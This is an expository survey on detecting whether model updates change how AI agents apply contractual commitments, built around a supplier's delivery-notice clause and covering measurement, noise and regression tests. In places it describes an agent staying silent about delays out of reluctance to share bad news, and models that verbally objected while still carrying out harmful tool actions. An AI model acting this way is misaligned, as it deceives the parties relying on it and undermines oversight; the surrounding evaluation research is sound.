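# Detecting whether an AI model update has changed how an agent interprets its commitments

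## What it means for an update to change how an agent reads a commitment

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks for a person or a firm, choosing actions and taking them through other software. Many agents work under commitments stated in words, such as a contract clause or a standing rule, that someone expects them to keep. Developers replace the model, retrain it or adjust its settings, sometimes without changing its name, and the agent may then apply the same words differently. Evidence about such changes comes from experiments on how language models interpret rules, tests that compare model versions, observation of deployed systems, and inspection of models' internals. Much of this research was designed to measure something else, such as the stability of automated graders, so its bearing on commitments is often indirect.

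Suppose a parts supplier and a factory each use an AI agent to handle their routine dealings. The supplier's agent has promised to notify the factory's agent "promptly" of any "material change" in delivery. The baseline version, the model in use when the firms made the agreement, treats a two-day delay as material and sends a notice. After an update, the agent sends one only when the delay exceeds five days, although the contract hasn't changed. The factory now gets no warning of a four-day delay and finds out when the lorry fails to arrive.

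### Defining a reading by cases

A model's reading of a commitment is the set of cases it treats as covered by the commitment's words. Language models do not always answer the same question the same way, so one run is not enough to establish a reading. Let r(M, c, x) be the share of repeated runs in which model M treats case x as falling under clause c. If the old version treats a three-day delay as material in 19 runs out of 20, r is 0.95. If the new version does so in 2 runs out of 20, r is 0.10. The reading has changed if r differs between the two versions, for the same clause and cases, by more than it varies within one version.

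Two measures summarise the difference over a set of n cases:

average change = (1/n) Σ [r(new, c, x) − r(old, c, x)]

average absolute change = (1/n) Σ |r(new, c, x) − r(old, c, x)|

Suppose there are ten cases, with delays of one to ten days, and each version always gives the same answer to the same case. The old version counts delays of two days or more as material, while the new version counts only delays of six days or more. They disagree about the four cases with delays of two to five days, so the average change is −0.4 and the average absolute change is 0.4. Suppose there are also four cases in which the goods arrive on time through a different port, which the old version ignored and the new version reports. The new version now applies the clause to these four cases but no longer applies it to the four delays, so the average change over all fourteen cases is zero, while the average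 absolute change is 8/14, or about 0.57.

Real updates produce this kind of cancellation. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two pairs of successive open models 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times each, and recorded the share of correct answers per question, which has the same form as r. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 percentage points higher than Llama 3, and Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5, yet 21% and 28% of the questions, respectively, changed by more than the method's allowance for random variation. The 28% needs some caution because shuffling the version labels for the Qwen pair could produce as many deteriorations as the real comparison did. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), which tracks successive revisions of a prompt, calls the total movement "churn" to distinguish it from the net difference in score.

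These are working definitions, but their parts have precedents. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) treats a judgement of compliance as a function of a scenario and a set of rules read through an interpretive strategy, so the same text can yield different verdicts. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) describes insurance-contract vignettes that also use cases to fix meaning, each pairing a provision with a scenario meant to test a term such as "reasonable steps".

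Both measures depend on the choice of cases. Over delays of one to a hundred days, the same shift in threshold gives an average change of only −0.04, because the two versions treat delays far from the threshold the same way. Neither measure shows which version is right, since the old one may have bothered the buyer with trivial changes. The agent also has to interpret "promptly", where the cases are lengths of time, and that interpretation can change while its interpretation of "material change" stays the same.

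Comparing two averages also doesn't show how the judgments changed. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) treated each version of a judge, a language model that scores other texts, as a map from objects to scores. They distinguished a shift of the whole scale, a reordering of the objects and a loss of the ability to tell objects apart. The delivery agent can fail in the same ways. Moving the threshold from two days to five shifts the scale, but longer delays still count as more serious. If the new version starts to weigh the value of the cargo above the length of the delay, the order of cases changes, and no new threshold in days will restore the old practice. A version that reports every change, however small, has lost the ability to tell cases apart.

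### Four things that resemble a change of reading

Chance alone can make two versions look different. A model computes a probability for each possible next word, then picks one at random according to those probabilities (Anthropic, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, 2025). Suppose the old version reports a three-day delay and the new version does not report an identical one. If the old version reported such delays in only six runs out of ten, this single difference is very weak evidence that the update changed anything. Random variation also inflates the average absolute change. Two samples of ten runs from one unchanged version, on a case where the true share is one half, will differ by about 0.18 on average. Careful studies therefore include a null test, which compares two samples from the same version.

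Some of the noise comes from settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly a model samples. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, attributed between 38% and 100% of the variation in repeated essay scores to temperature, depending on the judge. Small differences in the prompt add more noise. *Which Differences Matter?* (2026) reports that one model, Jev, changed its answers more often when a rule was reworded without changing its meaning than when the same prompt was repeated. A fair comparison therefore gives both versions exactly the same text.

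An update can also change how well a model works out the facts. Suppose a purchase order promises delivery on the 4th, an amendment brings the date forward to the 1st, and the carrier now expects the 7th. The delay is six days, but a version that overlooks the amendment counts three. It will then behave differently from a version that counts six, even if both treat a delay of more than five days as "material". An evaluator can test for this by stating the length of the delay and checking whether the difference persists. Zhang and Yang ran a similar test on models judging machine-learning research proposals, giving identical fact sheets to old and new versions in two model families. The fact sheets changed the gap between versions by 0.06 standard deviations, and the analysis ruled out an effect of 0.143 or more. Shared facts did not bring the scores together, so the versions differed mainly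 in how they turned facts into scores. Because scoring a proposal is quite different from applying a contract, the method is more likely to carry over than the size of the effect.

A missing definition is a special case of missing facts. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026), two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-terra and GPT-6-astra, followed a redefined term on 95.0% and 99.8% of 1,244 test items. Without the redefinition, both models used the usual meaning on about 98% of items. In the study's contract examples, the usual meanings suggested broader readings than the contracts allowed. If an annex to the supply contract defines "material change" as any delay over 48 hours, and an update causes the agent to stop loading the annex, the agent will appear to have reinterpreted the clause when it is only missing the definition.

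An update can also change an agent's style without changing how it reads a commitment. Suppose the old version tells a buyer that delivery will be four days late, while the new one sends a paragraph about carrier capacity with the revised date in the last line. Both have notified the buyer, but a test that searches for the word "late" would record the new version as breaking its promise. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked chatbots to score the same policies every day for a month and found that style and judgement can change separately. On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote comments about 16% longer than usual but hardly changed its scores for past presidential actions, though it did rate hypothetical reforms lower. On five days, Claude Opus 5 kept its comments at their usual length but moved its scores towards zero.

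The wording of a question can also distort the result. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked models whether using a tool was wise in a given situation, then reversed the question so that "No" meant the model should act. In 4 of the 16 models tested this way, most of the apparent reluctance to act came from a preference for the word "No". A test of the delivery clause should likewise ask both whether a delay is material and whether it is immaterial.

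A change in willingness to comply is the hardest change to distinguish from a change in interpretation. The new version might classify a three-day delay as material in its working notes and still not send the notice, because the buyer could cancel the order. Dong and colleagues use two terms from signal-detection theory that help describe the problem. Sensitivity is how well a model distinguishes situations that warrant action from those that do not, and the criterion is how much evidence it needs before it acts. Two releases of Mistral-Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had criteria on opposite sides of the neutral point, with one accepting actions less often than the rule warranted and the other more often. The move from two days to five raises the criterion. But a higher criterion could come from a narrower interpretation of "material" or from greater reluctance to send bad news,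 and counting notices does not distinguish between them.

One way to distinguish reluctance from a changed interpretation is to vary the pressure on the agent while keeping the delay fixed. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) draws on several accounts of compliance, including deterrence theory, which holds that an actor keeps a rule when the expected penalty for breaking it exceeds the expected benefit. The supplier's agent benefits from silence because the buyer doesn't cancel the order. If the agent resumes sending notices about three-day delays once the test scenario rules out cancellation, reluctance explains its silence better than interpretation does. The test is imperfect because a delay is arguably more material if it would lead the buyer to cancel.

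### What a model says a clause means, and what it does

Asking an agent to define a term may not reveal whether an update has changed how it applies that term. Both versions might say that a material change is one that would affect the buyer's plans, yet one might draw the line at two days and the other at five. Economists have long distinguished the preferences people state from those they reveal by choosing, and *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models. A similar distinction can be made for commitments, between a model's stated interpretation, which is how it explains a clause, and its enacted interpretation, which is the pattern in how it acts under that clause.

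A model's behaviour can differ widely from the rules it states. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models to describe their own safety policies in 45 categories of harm, sorted the answers into types of rule, and compared them with the models' behaviour in fresh conversations. Behaviour matched the stated rule on between about 25% of test items (Llama 3.3) and 80% (o4-mini), and o4-mini gave no usable account of its policy in 29% of the categories. However, many of the test prompts were linguistic variations on harmful requests, and GPT-4.1's refusal rate fell from 67% on the original prompts to 23% on the variations. Some of those failures may have occurred because the model didn't recognise a disguised request, rather than because of how it interpreted its rule.

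A verdict on a described case, such as whether a four-day delay is material, falls between a definition and an action. Verdicts are easy to collect, but they remove most of the commercial pressure the agent would face when acting, and the buyer relies on the notices it receives. A study that estimates r from verdicts therefore measures something different from one that estimates it from the agent's conduct, and an update can change either without changing the other.

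### What an update can change

The deepest kind of update changes a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its responses. A new release has new weights. So does a fine-tuned model, which has been trained further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as the supplier's past correspondence with customers. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, warns that changing the weights can alter behaviour anywhere, including on tasks unrelated to the reason for the update.

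Other updates don't change the weights. The operator may rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, or change the reasoning setting, which controls how much the model reasons in writing before it answers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints about its coding agent in spring 2026 to three such causes. The company had lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. A bug kept discarding the agent's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once gone idle. And a new line in the system prompt limited the length of replies, which one later evaluation linked to a 3% drop in performance. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the weights were unaffected. An instruction to be brief could plausibly also lead an agent to leave out a few notices to the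 buyer about small delays.

The serving software, the programs that run a model on particular chips and distribute requests among them, can also alter output. In August 2025 a routing error sent some requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, affecting 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Testing a model through a hosting platform measures the combined effect of the weights and the serving software. Sunkavalli found that new versions of essay graders shifted average scores by up to 133 points out of 1,000, but could not tell how much of each shift came from the weights. The cause of a change matters to an engineer who has to repair the agent, though it may not matter to a buyer who misses a warning.

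### Activations, and who can see them

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called an activation. Each token's activation can depend on those of earlier tokens, and the model generates its answer from the last token's activation after the final layer. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) uses this structure to separate what a model represents from how it reads that information out into an answer.

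In Laubrock's experiments, simple classifiers trained on the activations of six open models could tell human-written German texts from AI-written ones, but the models' own answers could not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. Training the raw models to be assistants made these answers worse on average. On another task, judging whether negated statements were true, the same kind of training improved several models' answers, although their activations already encoded whether the statements were true. By analogy, both versions of the delivery agent might represent a four-day delay as serious in their activations, and the update might have changed only whether this leads the agent to send a notice.

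Inspecting activations requires white-box access, the ability to examine a model's weights and internal states. The developer has it, and so does anyone who runs a model with published weights on their own machines. A supplier that rents a closed model normally has only black-box access, meaning it can send inputs and see outputs, though it also knows its own system prompt. The buyer may have even less access. If it has no right to submit test cases, it sees only the notices it receives, and learns that one is missing when goods arrive late.

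### What each kind of evidence can observe

Experiments on rule interpretation show which features of a text or prompt change a model's verdicts, because the researcher controls both, but they do not show whether a particular agent has changed. A regression test checks for this by running a fixed set of cases on the old and new versions and estimating r for each. It requires access to the old version or its recorded answers, and it can miss any shift outside its cases. Observing a deployed model covers the whole system in use, including unannounced changes to prompts and serving software, but seldom identifies the cause of a change.

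Comparing the internals of two versions can reveal changes that don't show in their answers. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and its internal readings shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. With reasoning on, its answers barely changed until that share reached 90%, although the same weights gave steadily shifting answers with reasoning off. Internal changes are less reliable as evidence that answers have changed. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined signals ranging from the model's confidence to shifts in its internal representations and found none that works everywhere. Someone who sees an internal change in the supplier's model therefore still has to ask both versions about the four-day delay.

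## Experiments on how language models interpret rules and contract terms

Most experiments on rule interpretation keep the text of a rule fixed and change something else, such as the model, the wording of the question or the part of the document the model can see. Few of them involve an update, but they show how much two readings of the same words can differ and which kinds of words produce the largest differences. These results are a reasonable guide to where an update could do the most damage.

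### Different models, same rule

He and colleagues took 56 of the principles that Anthropic published in 2023 to guide the training of its model Claude and rephrased them as rules, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity". They had five open models (two Qwen, two Gemma and one Llama) judge whether chatbot responses complied, using real conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The models applied all 56 rules to 1,000 conversations and the five most disputed rules to 5,000.

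If p is the share of the five models that judge a response compliant, their disagreement about it is the Shannon entropy of the verdicts:

D = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

D is 0 when all five models agree, 0.72 when one dissents and 0.97 when they split three to two. A rule's score is its average D over many conversations. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For a rule about universal equality and another about desiring only humanity's benefit, at least one model dissented in more than 85% of them. One dissenter in five is an easy threshold to meet, though, and random variation within a single model will sometimes produce one.

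*Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) separates variation between runs of the same model from real differences between models. Six models judged Korean customer-support dialogues against written rules, and each repeated its verdicts three times. Agreement was measured with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Among a model's own repeated verdicts, kappa was at least 0.85 for five of the models and 0.74 for the sixth. Between models from different providers, it averaged 0.55 with the rules in Korean and 0.71 with the rules in English. Asking the models to give reasons before the verdict raised these averages to 0.64 and 0.78. Most of the disagreement therefore came from the models reading the rules differently.

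Models often differ in how far they look beyond a rule's literal words. He and colleagues tested this with two instructions borrowed from legal theory. The narrow instruction was to stick to the text, as textualist judges do, and the broad one was to follow the rule's purpose. Five models judged the conversations under each instruction and with neither. For conversations where the two instructions produced opposite verdicts, the researchers checked which verdict the model had reached without instructions. All five models leaned towards broad readings on average, but to different degrees, and the pattern varied by rule. Most read a rule against toxicity and racism narrowly, while broad readings dominated for a rule about existential risks.

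The supply contract can be read in the same two ways. A literal reading of "material change" in delivery might cover only the date and the quantity, while a reading based on the term's purpose also covers a switch to another port that forces the factory to rebook its lorries. The models in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* divided in this way over 36 cases where a client described an exceptional situation only indirectly. The share of verdicts that followed the literal reading ranged from 43% for one model to 92% for another. Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed the literal reading more often when the rule was in Korean (78% of verdicts) than when it was in English (65%).

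### Telling models how to read, and rewriting the rule

He and colleagues tried two remedies. They first left the rules unchanged and told all five models to follow the same interpretive strategy, one of twelve adapted from legal practice. On each of the five most disputed rules, disagreement was at or near its highest when the models received no strategy. Many of the strategies reduced disagreement over a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

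Rewriting the rules had a larger effect, although the test was different. A single model, Qwen2.5-32B, judged each conversation under all twelve strategies, so D measured disagreement among its twelve readings. A smaller model proposed new wordings, and the researchers selected those that reduced D. In one version, they also trained the smaller model with a reward for short edits. Across five rules, average disagreement on 5,000 fresh conversations started between 0.27 and 0.41 and fell below 0.10. For a rule about long-term risks to humanity, it fell from 0.337 to 0.016.

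Making a rule clearer can also change its meaning. One original rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, but the revised rule only forbids promoting or condoning them. A response that never mentions torture satisfies the new wording but arguably not the old one. Seven people compared the original and revised texts, and most saw no substantial change in meaning in the revisions that He and colleagues selected. The parties to a contract might still care about the difference. Replacing "material change" with "a delay of more than 48 hours" would get most readers to agree on what the term means, but the factory would no longer be warned about the port.

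### When the model cannot see the definition

Contracts often give ordinary words a special meaning, defined only once and many pages from the clauses that depend on it. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao studied how models interpret clauses without those definitions. In one example, a distribution agreement defines "Trademarks" as only the names listed in an exhibit, and another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. When asked whether the distributor must report a similar name that is not on the list, GPT-5.6-terra answered incorrectly until it was shown the definition. A reader can't tell from the reporting clause alone that the word has a narrow meaning. This problem can easily arise in practice because many systems show a model only a few retrieved passages. In the study's retrieval tests on contracts, those passages included the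 relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time.

To find out which words cause trouble, Wu and Xiao invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, and wrote multiple-choice questions with four options. Two models answered the same 456 questions without the definitions, with these error rates:

| Type of term | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6-astra |
|---|---|---|
| Common words with a new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |
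| Invented words | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Words in their usual sense | 14.8% | 4.2% |

Invented words caused fewer errors than familiar words with a new meaning, even though invented words are rarer than any of the others. A likely explanation is that the model uses a familiar word's usual meaning when nothing indicates a different one. On questions from real contracts, GPT-5.6-terra had an estimated error rate of 13.2% without the definitions. Error rates were between 14.6% and 30.1% on terms from Reddit communities and a cryptocurrency exchange's documentation, but many of those questions had more than one defensible answer.

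Asking DeepSeek V4 Flash the same questions again did little to expose its errors. The model got 229 of 761 synthetic questions wrong on its first attempt. Wu and Xiao then sampled ten more answers to each question at a high temperature, and on 93 of the 229 (41%) all ten repeated the same wrong answer. A majority vote would have left 142 errors in place. The model's stated confidence did not help much either. On questions that gave common words a new meaning, it distinguished right answers from wrong ones slightly worse than chance.

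A consistent answer therefore doesn't prove that a model interprets the clause as the parties agreed. An r close to 0 or 1 shows that a version applies the clause consistently to a case, but every run draws on the same prior understanding of the word, so repeating the question cannot correct a mistaken one. For the same reason, agreement between models is weak evidence. DeepSeek V4 Flash also failed 78% of the synthetic questions that GPT-6-astra got wrong, when the expected figure would be 29% if their errors were independent.

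Comparing versions is harder when an agent hasn't loaded all of its contract. Suppose an annex to the supply contract defines "delivery" as the moment the goods clear customs, but the supplier's agent has never loaded the annex. Two successive versions could both treat arrival at the port as delivery, and a test would correctly report no change in interpretation, although both are wrong.

### How much a written definition repairs

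Supplying the source's definition of the term removed most of the errors on the invented vocabularies. DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy rose from 69.9% to 96.6%, with 209 errors corrected and six new ones introduced. When the model instead wrote its own explanation of the term from general knowledge, accuracy reached only 70.8%, because the explanation introduced nearly as many errors as it corrected.

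The gain was smaller in real contracts. On 1,500 questions, the contract's own definition raised GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy from 78.7% to 84.0%. It fixed 163 errors but turned 83 correct answers into wrong ones, and about half of the original errors remained. One possible reason is that some definitions refer to other parts of the document, such as an exhibit that the published contract omits. Faulty questions may also explain part of the shortfall. A model drafted the answer keys, and when one of the researchers checked 27 questions against the sources, 14 were invalid or impossible to settle. Most of the 27 were questions on which two checking models had disagreed. On a separate set of 671 contract questions, built around the definitions themselves, the original definition raised accuracy from 77.2% to 98.2%, while a paraphrase raised it to only 90.3%.

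Written definitions therefore help only partly. They work best when the agent receives the original wording, and any exhibit the definition refers to, every time it applies the clause. They help less when a word like "material" is defined using another open-ended word, such as "significant".

### Changing only the question

A model's interpretation of a contract clause can change with the wording of the question, even when the clause and the facts stay the same. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues gave 15 models 138 short insurance disputes and asked in nine ways whether the policy covered the loss. For example, they reversed "yes or no" to "no or yes", or asked whether the model agreed that the policyholder was not covered. The model reached the same verdict all nine times in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute.

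That figure overstates the problem for a current agent. Some of the nine questions contain double negatives that people also find hard, and most of the models were small or had received little training beyond predicting text. GPT-4, the most extensively trained of the 15, gave the same verdict under at least eight of the nine wordings in 68 of the 138 disputes. It also came closest to human judgement. A simple rule based on its probabilities predicted the majority view of human readers 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "covered".

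Newer models are steadier, but they still change some judgments when the prompt changes. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) reports tests on contract documents that kept the question and the permitted answers fixed but changed other parts of the request. Claude Haiku changed 15 of its 90 judgments, and its accuracy fell from 87.8% to 77.8%. In another comparison, Claude Sonnet scored 74 out of 90 both times, but it made one new error and corrected an earlier one. These shifts are another reason to keep the whole prompt fixed when comparing model versions.

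### Hard cases with the same question every time

On legal questions that divide human judges, a language model can give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Blair-Stanek and Van Durme collected 500 US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented. They used OpenAI's o1 to condense each decision into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with the names changed. They then asked each of three models 20 times per question which party should win, with the temperature set to 0, which should make the answers as repeatable as possible.

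Claude 3.5 gave both answers at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A question counted as unstable if even one of the 20 runs gave a different answer, and many of the unstable questions for GPT-4o and Gemini had nearly unanimous answers. Instability on a question in one model was only weakly correlated with instability on the same question in another (0.12 to 0.18).

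A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in them, only differences in how the model weighed the arguments. One dispute was about whether a restriction on commercial speech went further than necessary, and the models answered yes in some runs and no in others. Applying terms like "promptly" and "material" requires the same kind of weighing. For a borderline delay, r may be near one half even before an update, so a small change in how the new version weighs the considerations could reverse its usual answer.

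### Recovering a hidden clause

The law professors Arbel and Hoffman (2026) report a more favourable result in *Generative Gap Filling*. They hid a clause in each of three real contracts, described a dispute that the clause would settle, and asked members of the public, lawyers and six models which of four outcomes the clause specified. The models were right 88.3% of the time, compared with 55% for members of the public and 59% for lawyers. On another 119 commercial contracts, most of them filed in 2026, the models were right 87% of the time.

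The experiment responds to a criticism of the professors' earlier work. They had asked an OpenAI model about a prenuptial agreement that counted the years of marriage up to the filing of a divorce petition. The couple disputed whether this meant the first petition or a later one. The model gave a 94.72% probability to "second" and 0.68% to "first". Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) object in *Generative Misinterpretation* that small changes to the model, its settings or its input can reverse such answers, and that a confident answer does not show that the method measures meaning. Hiding a clause that the parties signed provides a known answer to check the model's prediction against. It doesn't resolve the objection about stability, and predicting a missing clause is a different task from applying one that is present.

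The models did much worse on unusual terms. Arbel and Hoffman had a model sort the 119 hidden clauses into those that followed the legal or market default and those that reversed it. Accuracy was 93.6% on conventional clauses and 59.8% on reversed ones. The sorting was exploratory, and experts might classify some clauses differently, but a second test gave a similar result. When the researchers rewrote the three original contracts to favour the other party, accuracy fell from 88% to 60%. Given only the contract's title, the models scored 68%, so much of their success came from prior information about what such contracts usually say. Arbel and Hoffman note that 60% exceeds the human scores, but the human readers saw only the original three contracts, so the scores are not directly comparable.

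All six models also missed the same five contracts, each of which reversed a convention. One was a licence that let its holder sublicense to anyone without asking permission. In a supply agreement between a bottle maker and a tea company, the hidden clause allowed the maker to charge for bottles it had produced based on the buyer's forecast. In 84 of 120 runs, the models worked out that the buyer had to pay, but they never identified the right price. In 81 of those 84 runs, they chose the contract price printed elsewhere in the agreement. This is the same kind of stable error that Wu and Xiao found, except that here the models relied on a conspicuous number instead of a familiar word.

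### Why the results are compatible

A model can be highly accurate and still be unstable on many questions. One that answers every question correctly in 19 runs out of 20 is 95% accurate, but by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's definition it is unstable on every question. Their questions also came from cases that had split a panel of judges, whereas most of Arbel and Hoffman's clauses were ordinary commercial terms with one answer that fitted the rest of the deal. When Arbel and Hoffman selected disputes that models had tended to get wrong from the description alone, models given the full contract answered a yes-or-no question correctly 49% of the time.

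The studies also used different models. Arbel and Hoffman used leading systems from 2026, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used systems from 2024, and most of the models in *Prompting from the bench* were weaker still. Newer models have probably lost some of the instability found in the older studies, but they still rely on convention. GPT-6-astra got more than a third of the questions wrong when a common word had an unstated new meaning. A model that relies on convention will do well on a sample of standard clauses but fail on the few that the parties negotiated specially.

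### How little compares successive versions

None of these experiments was designed to test an update, and there appears to be no published study that gives successive versions of one model the same contract clauses and measures whether their readings differ by more than noise. Differences between models from separate companies show that a text permits several readings, but not how often an update moves a model from one reading to another. Successive versions may share enough training that they differ less. The panel used by He and colleagues included Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, and Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, but they treated all five models as independent interpreters and did not compare older versions with newer ones.

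*Prompting from the bench* comes closest to a before-and-after comparison on fixed clauses, because it tested several models before and after they were trained to follow instructions. When asked the plain yes-or-no question, Llama 3.1 8B found the policyholder covered in 80 of the 138 disputes before this training and none afterwards. For Gemma 7B, the number rose from 39 to 131. Changes this large more likely reflect a new preference for the word "yes" or "no" than a new understanding of the policies. Instruction training is also a much bigger change than a routine update.

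The closest evidence on released versions of commercial models comes from essay grading. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of model versions that graded essays against one written standard. Grading severity shifted in all five pairs, but not in a consistent direction. Agreement with the reference scores improved from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by more from 4.5 to 4.6. A firm that found one update harmless would therefore have learned little about the next.

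A model's behavior can change even when its version number does not. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a Claude model whose answers to moral questions shifted, although its developer documents that the model behind the name stays fixed. One component of its bias halved while another stayed the same, so a single summary score could have missed the change. The model reasoned before answering in 59% of runs in June and in all runs under a later configuration.

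### The terms most exposed to an update

Without direct evidence, the best guide to which terms an update might affect is where models already disagree, give inconsistent readings or fall back on convention. By that standard, familiar words that the contract defines more narrowly than usual are among the terms most at risk, particularly when the definitions are in an annex. The agent's reading then depends on whether the software retrieves the annex as well as on the model, and an update can change both. Clauses that reverse market practice carry a similar risk. If the supplier agreed to report every delay, including short ones that the industry ignores, a version that relies more on convention could stop reporting the short ones.

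Model updates pose a different risk for standards that require weighing, such as "material", "promptly" and "reasonable". Interpretations should be fairly stable in clear cases, since almost any version will treat a month's delay as material. They are more likely to change in borderline cases, where runs already differ and narrow and broad readings lead to different results. Exceptions that depend on a clause's purpose carry a similar risk, given how widely models differed when a client only implied the exceptional facts.

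A conventional term with a numerical threshold, stated in the text the agent always sees, is probably the least likely to be interpreted differently after an update. The parties can make some of their terms numerical, for example by replacing "promptly" with "within four hours", but this makes the contract less flexible. They could also name the model whose interpretation will govern, as Arbel and Hoffman propose, although that model may be updated too. For terms that must stay open-ended, the supplier and the factory can agree on worked cases when they sign, including a three-day delay, a new port and a partial shipment, and record how the baseline version treats each one.

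## Regression tests that compare two versions on the same cases

The supplier and the factory can turn their worked cases into a regression test. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping the set of cases fixed and rerunning it whenever the model version, prompts, retrieval settings or underlying documents change. Under that scheme, a new version may word its answers differently, but a new factual error or weaker refusal counts as a failure.

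Testing one clause is harder because many cases have no agreed right answer. The factory mainly wants to know whether the agent still applies "promptly" and "material change" as the baseline version did, so the baseline's answers become the standard, even where they are debatable. The evaluator has to collect those answers while the baseline version is still available.

### Writing the cases

A test of the delivery clause might have 50 cases, each stating the promised date, the expected date, the quantity and the port. A few cases are clear, such as a month's delay or an on-time delivery. Most are near the boundary, such as a delay of two to five days, a switch to another port or a slightly short shipment.

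Clear cases rarely distinguish two versions. Cacioli had to set aside 52% of the questions for one pair of models and 67% for the other because each version got them right every time or wrong every time. A test should still keep some clear cases, since a change in one would be serious and the old version's confidence is an imperfect guide to what will change. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, the old model's confidence only partly explained which correct answers became wrong after an update.

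The evaluator then describes each case in several ways, so that the result doesn't depend on one choice of words. Kaplan did this for tests of dispositions, such as a model's willingness to accept being shut down. Two of the three test sets had 30 questions each, and a separate model wrote six paraphrases of every question. The third had 35 harmful requests without paraphrases. In a test of the delivery clause, the evaluator should vary only the description of the case, not the text of the clause.

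Paraphrases of a question don't count as extra cases, because a model tends to answer them alike. In Kaplan's data, this correlation multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. Fifty cases in six wordings each produce 300 prompts, but the sample size for the statistics is still 50.

### Asking for a verdict and setting a task

Some test cases should ask the agent whether a change is material, and others should give it a shipment to manage and record what it does. The two kinds of case can give different results. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, loaded the same role description, memories and rules onto three open models from different developers. Each agent explained how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, chose among several options in a workplace scenario, and then answered a challenge to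 its choice.

Across 5,760 runs in 12 regulated fields, all three models claimed full compliance. But under pressure, some pairs of models differed more in their decisions than the same model did between two sessions. An evaluator who had only asked about policy would have concluded that nothing had changed. These tests swapped one developer's model for another's, however, and an ordinary update may make less difference.

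Choosing an option from a list is still not the same as acting. In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) gave 30 models simulated office tools, such as one that filters job candidates, and made unethical requests. In 8.57% of the cases where a model made a substantive tool call, it refused or objected in words while carrying out the harmful action. That figure is uncertain because the judges agreed that such mismatches occur but not on how many there were, and a human who checked the main judge's labels confirmed only two thirds of the mismatches it reported.

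For the delivery clause, the evaluator can give the agent a simulated mailbox and order system, then send it a message from the carrier with a new arrival date. The test records whether the agent writes to the factory, how long it takes and whether the message contains the new date. The test has to check the content because an email about an invoice, for example, doesn't notify the factory of a delay. Control tasks, such as an explicit instruction to send a notice, show whether the agent can use the mailbox. In *Lumen-bench*, the models completed only 82.8% of 3,300 legitimate requests, so some failures to act reflect a lack of skill.

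### Running both versions and pairing the answers

Each version should answer every prompt several times, each in a fresh conversation. Cacioli compared ten runs per question with the common practice of a single run at temperature 0. The single run missed 42% of the questions whose answers had reliably changed, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were within the range of noise. Cacioli estimates that three runs per question give a reliability of 0.90. Borderline cases will need more runs, because that estimate includes many questions that a model always answered the same way.

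The evaluator then compares the two versions on each case and averages the changes. This pairing makes the comparison more precise because a month's delay and a one-day delay produce very different shares, and the test compares the versions only on the same delay.

*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) reports a paired test on another open-ended standard, whether a research paper deserves acceptance at a conference. Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 reviewed the same 183 randomly chosen submissions using the same form, and the share rated acceptable was 52 percentage points lower with Opus 5.5. Between two Gemini models, the share fell by 53 points on 60 submissions. No paper moved up in either comparison. When Guo reran an unchanged version on about 24 papers, at most five switched between acceptable and unacceptable. The Opus versions still differed by 79 points when told that about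 30% of submissions are accepted.

To find where the change arose, Guo also had each version rate critiques written by both versions, with the scores and recommendations removed. Replacing the earlier Opus critique with the later one lowered the share of acceptable ratings by 35 points, so much of the change came from what the versions wrote about a paper before they rated it. The rest is harder to interpret, because the newer version rated the same critiques more leniently than the older one when it saw only the critique, but more harshly when it also saw the paper. An evaluator of the delivery agent could similarly ask each version to decide from the other's summary of the shipment.

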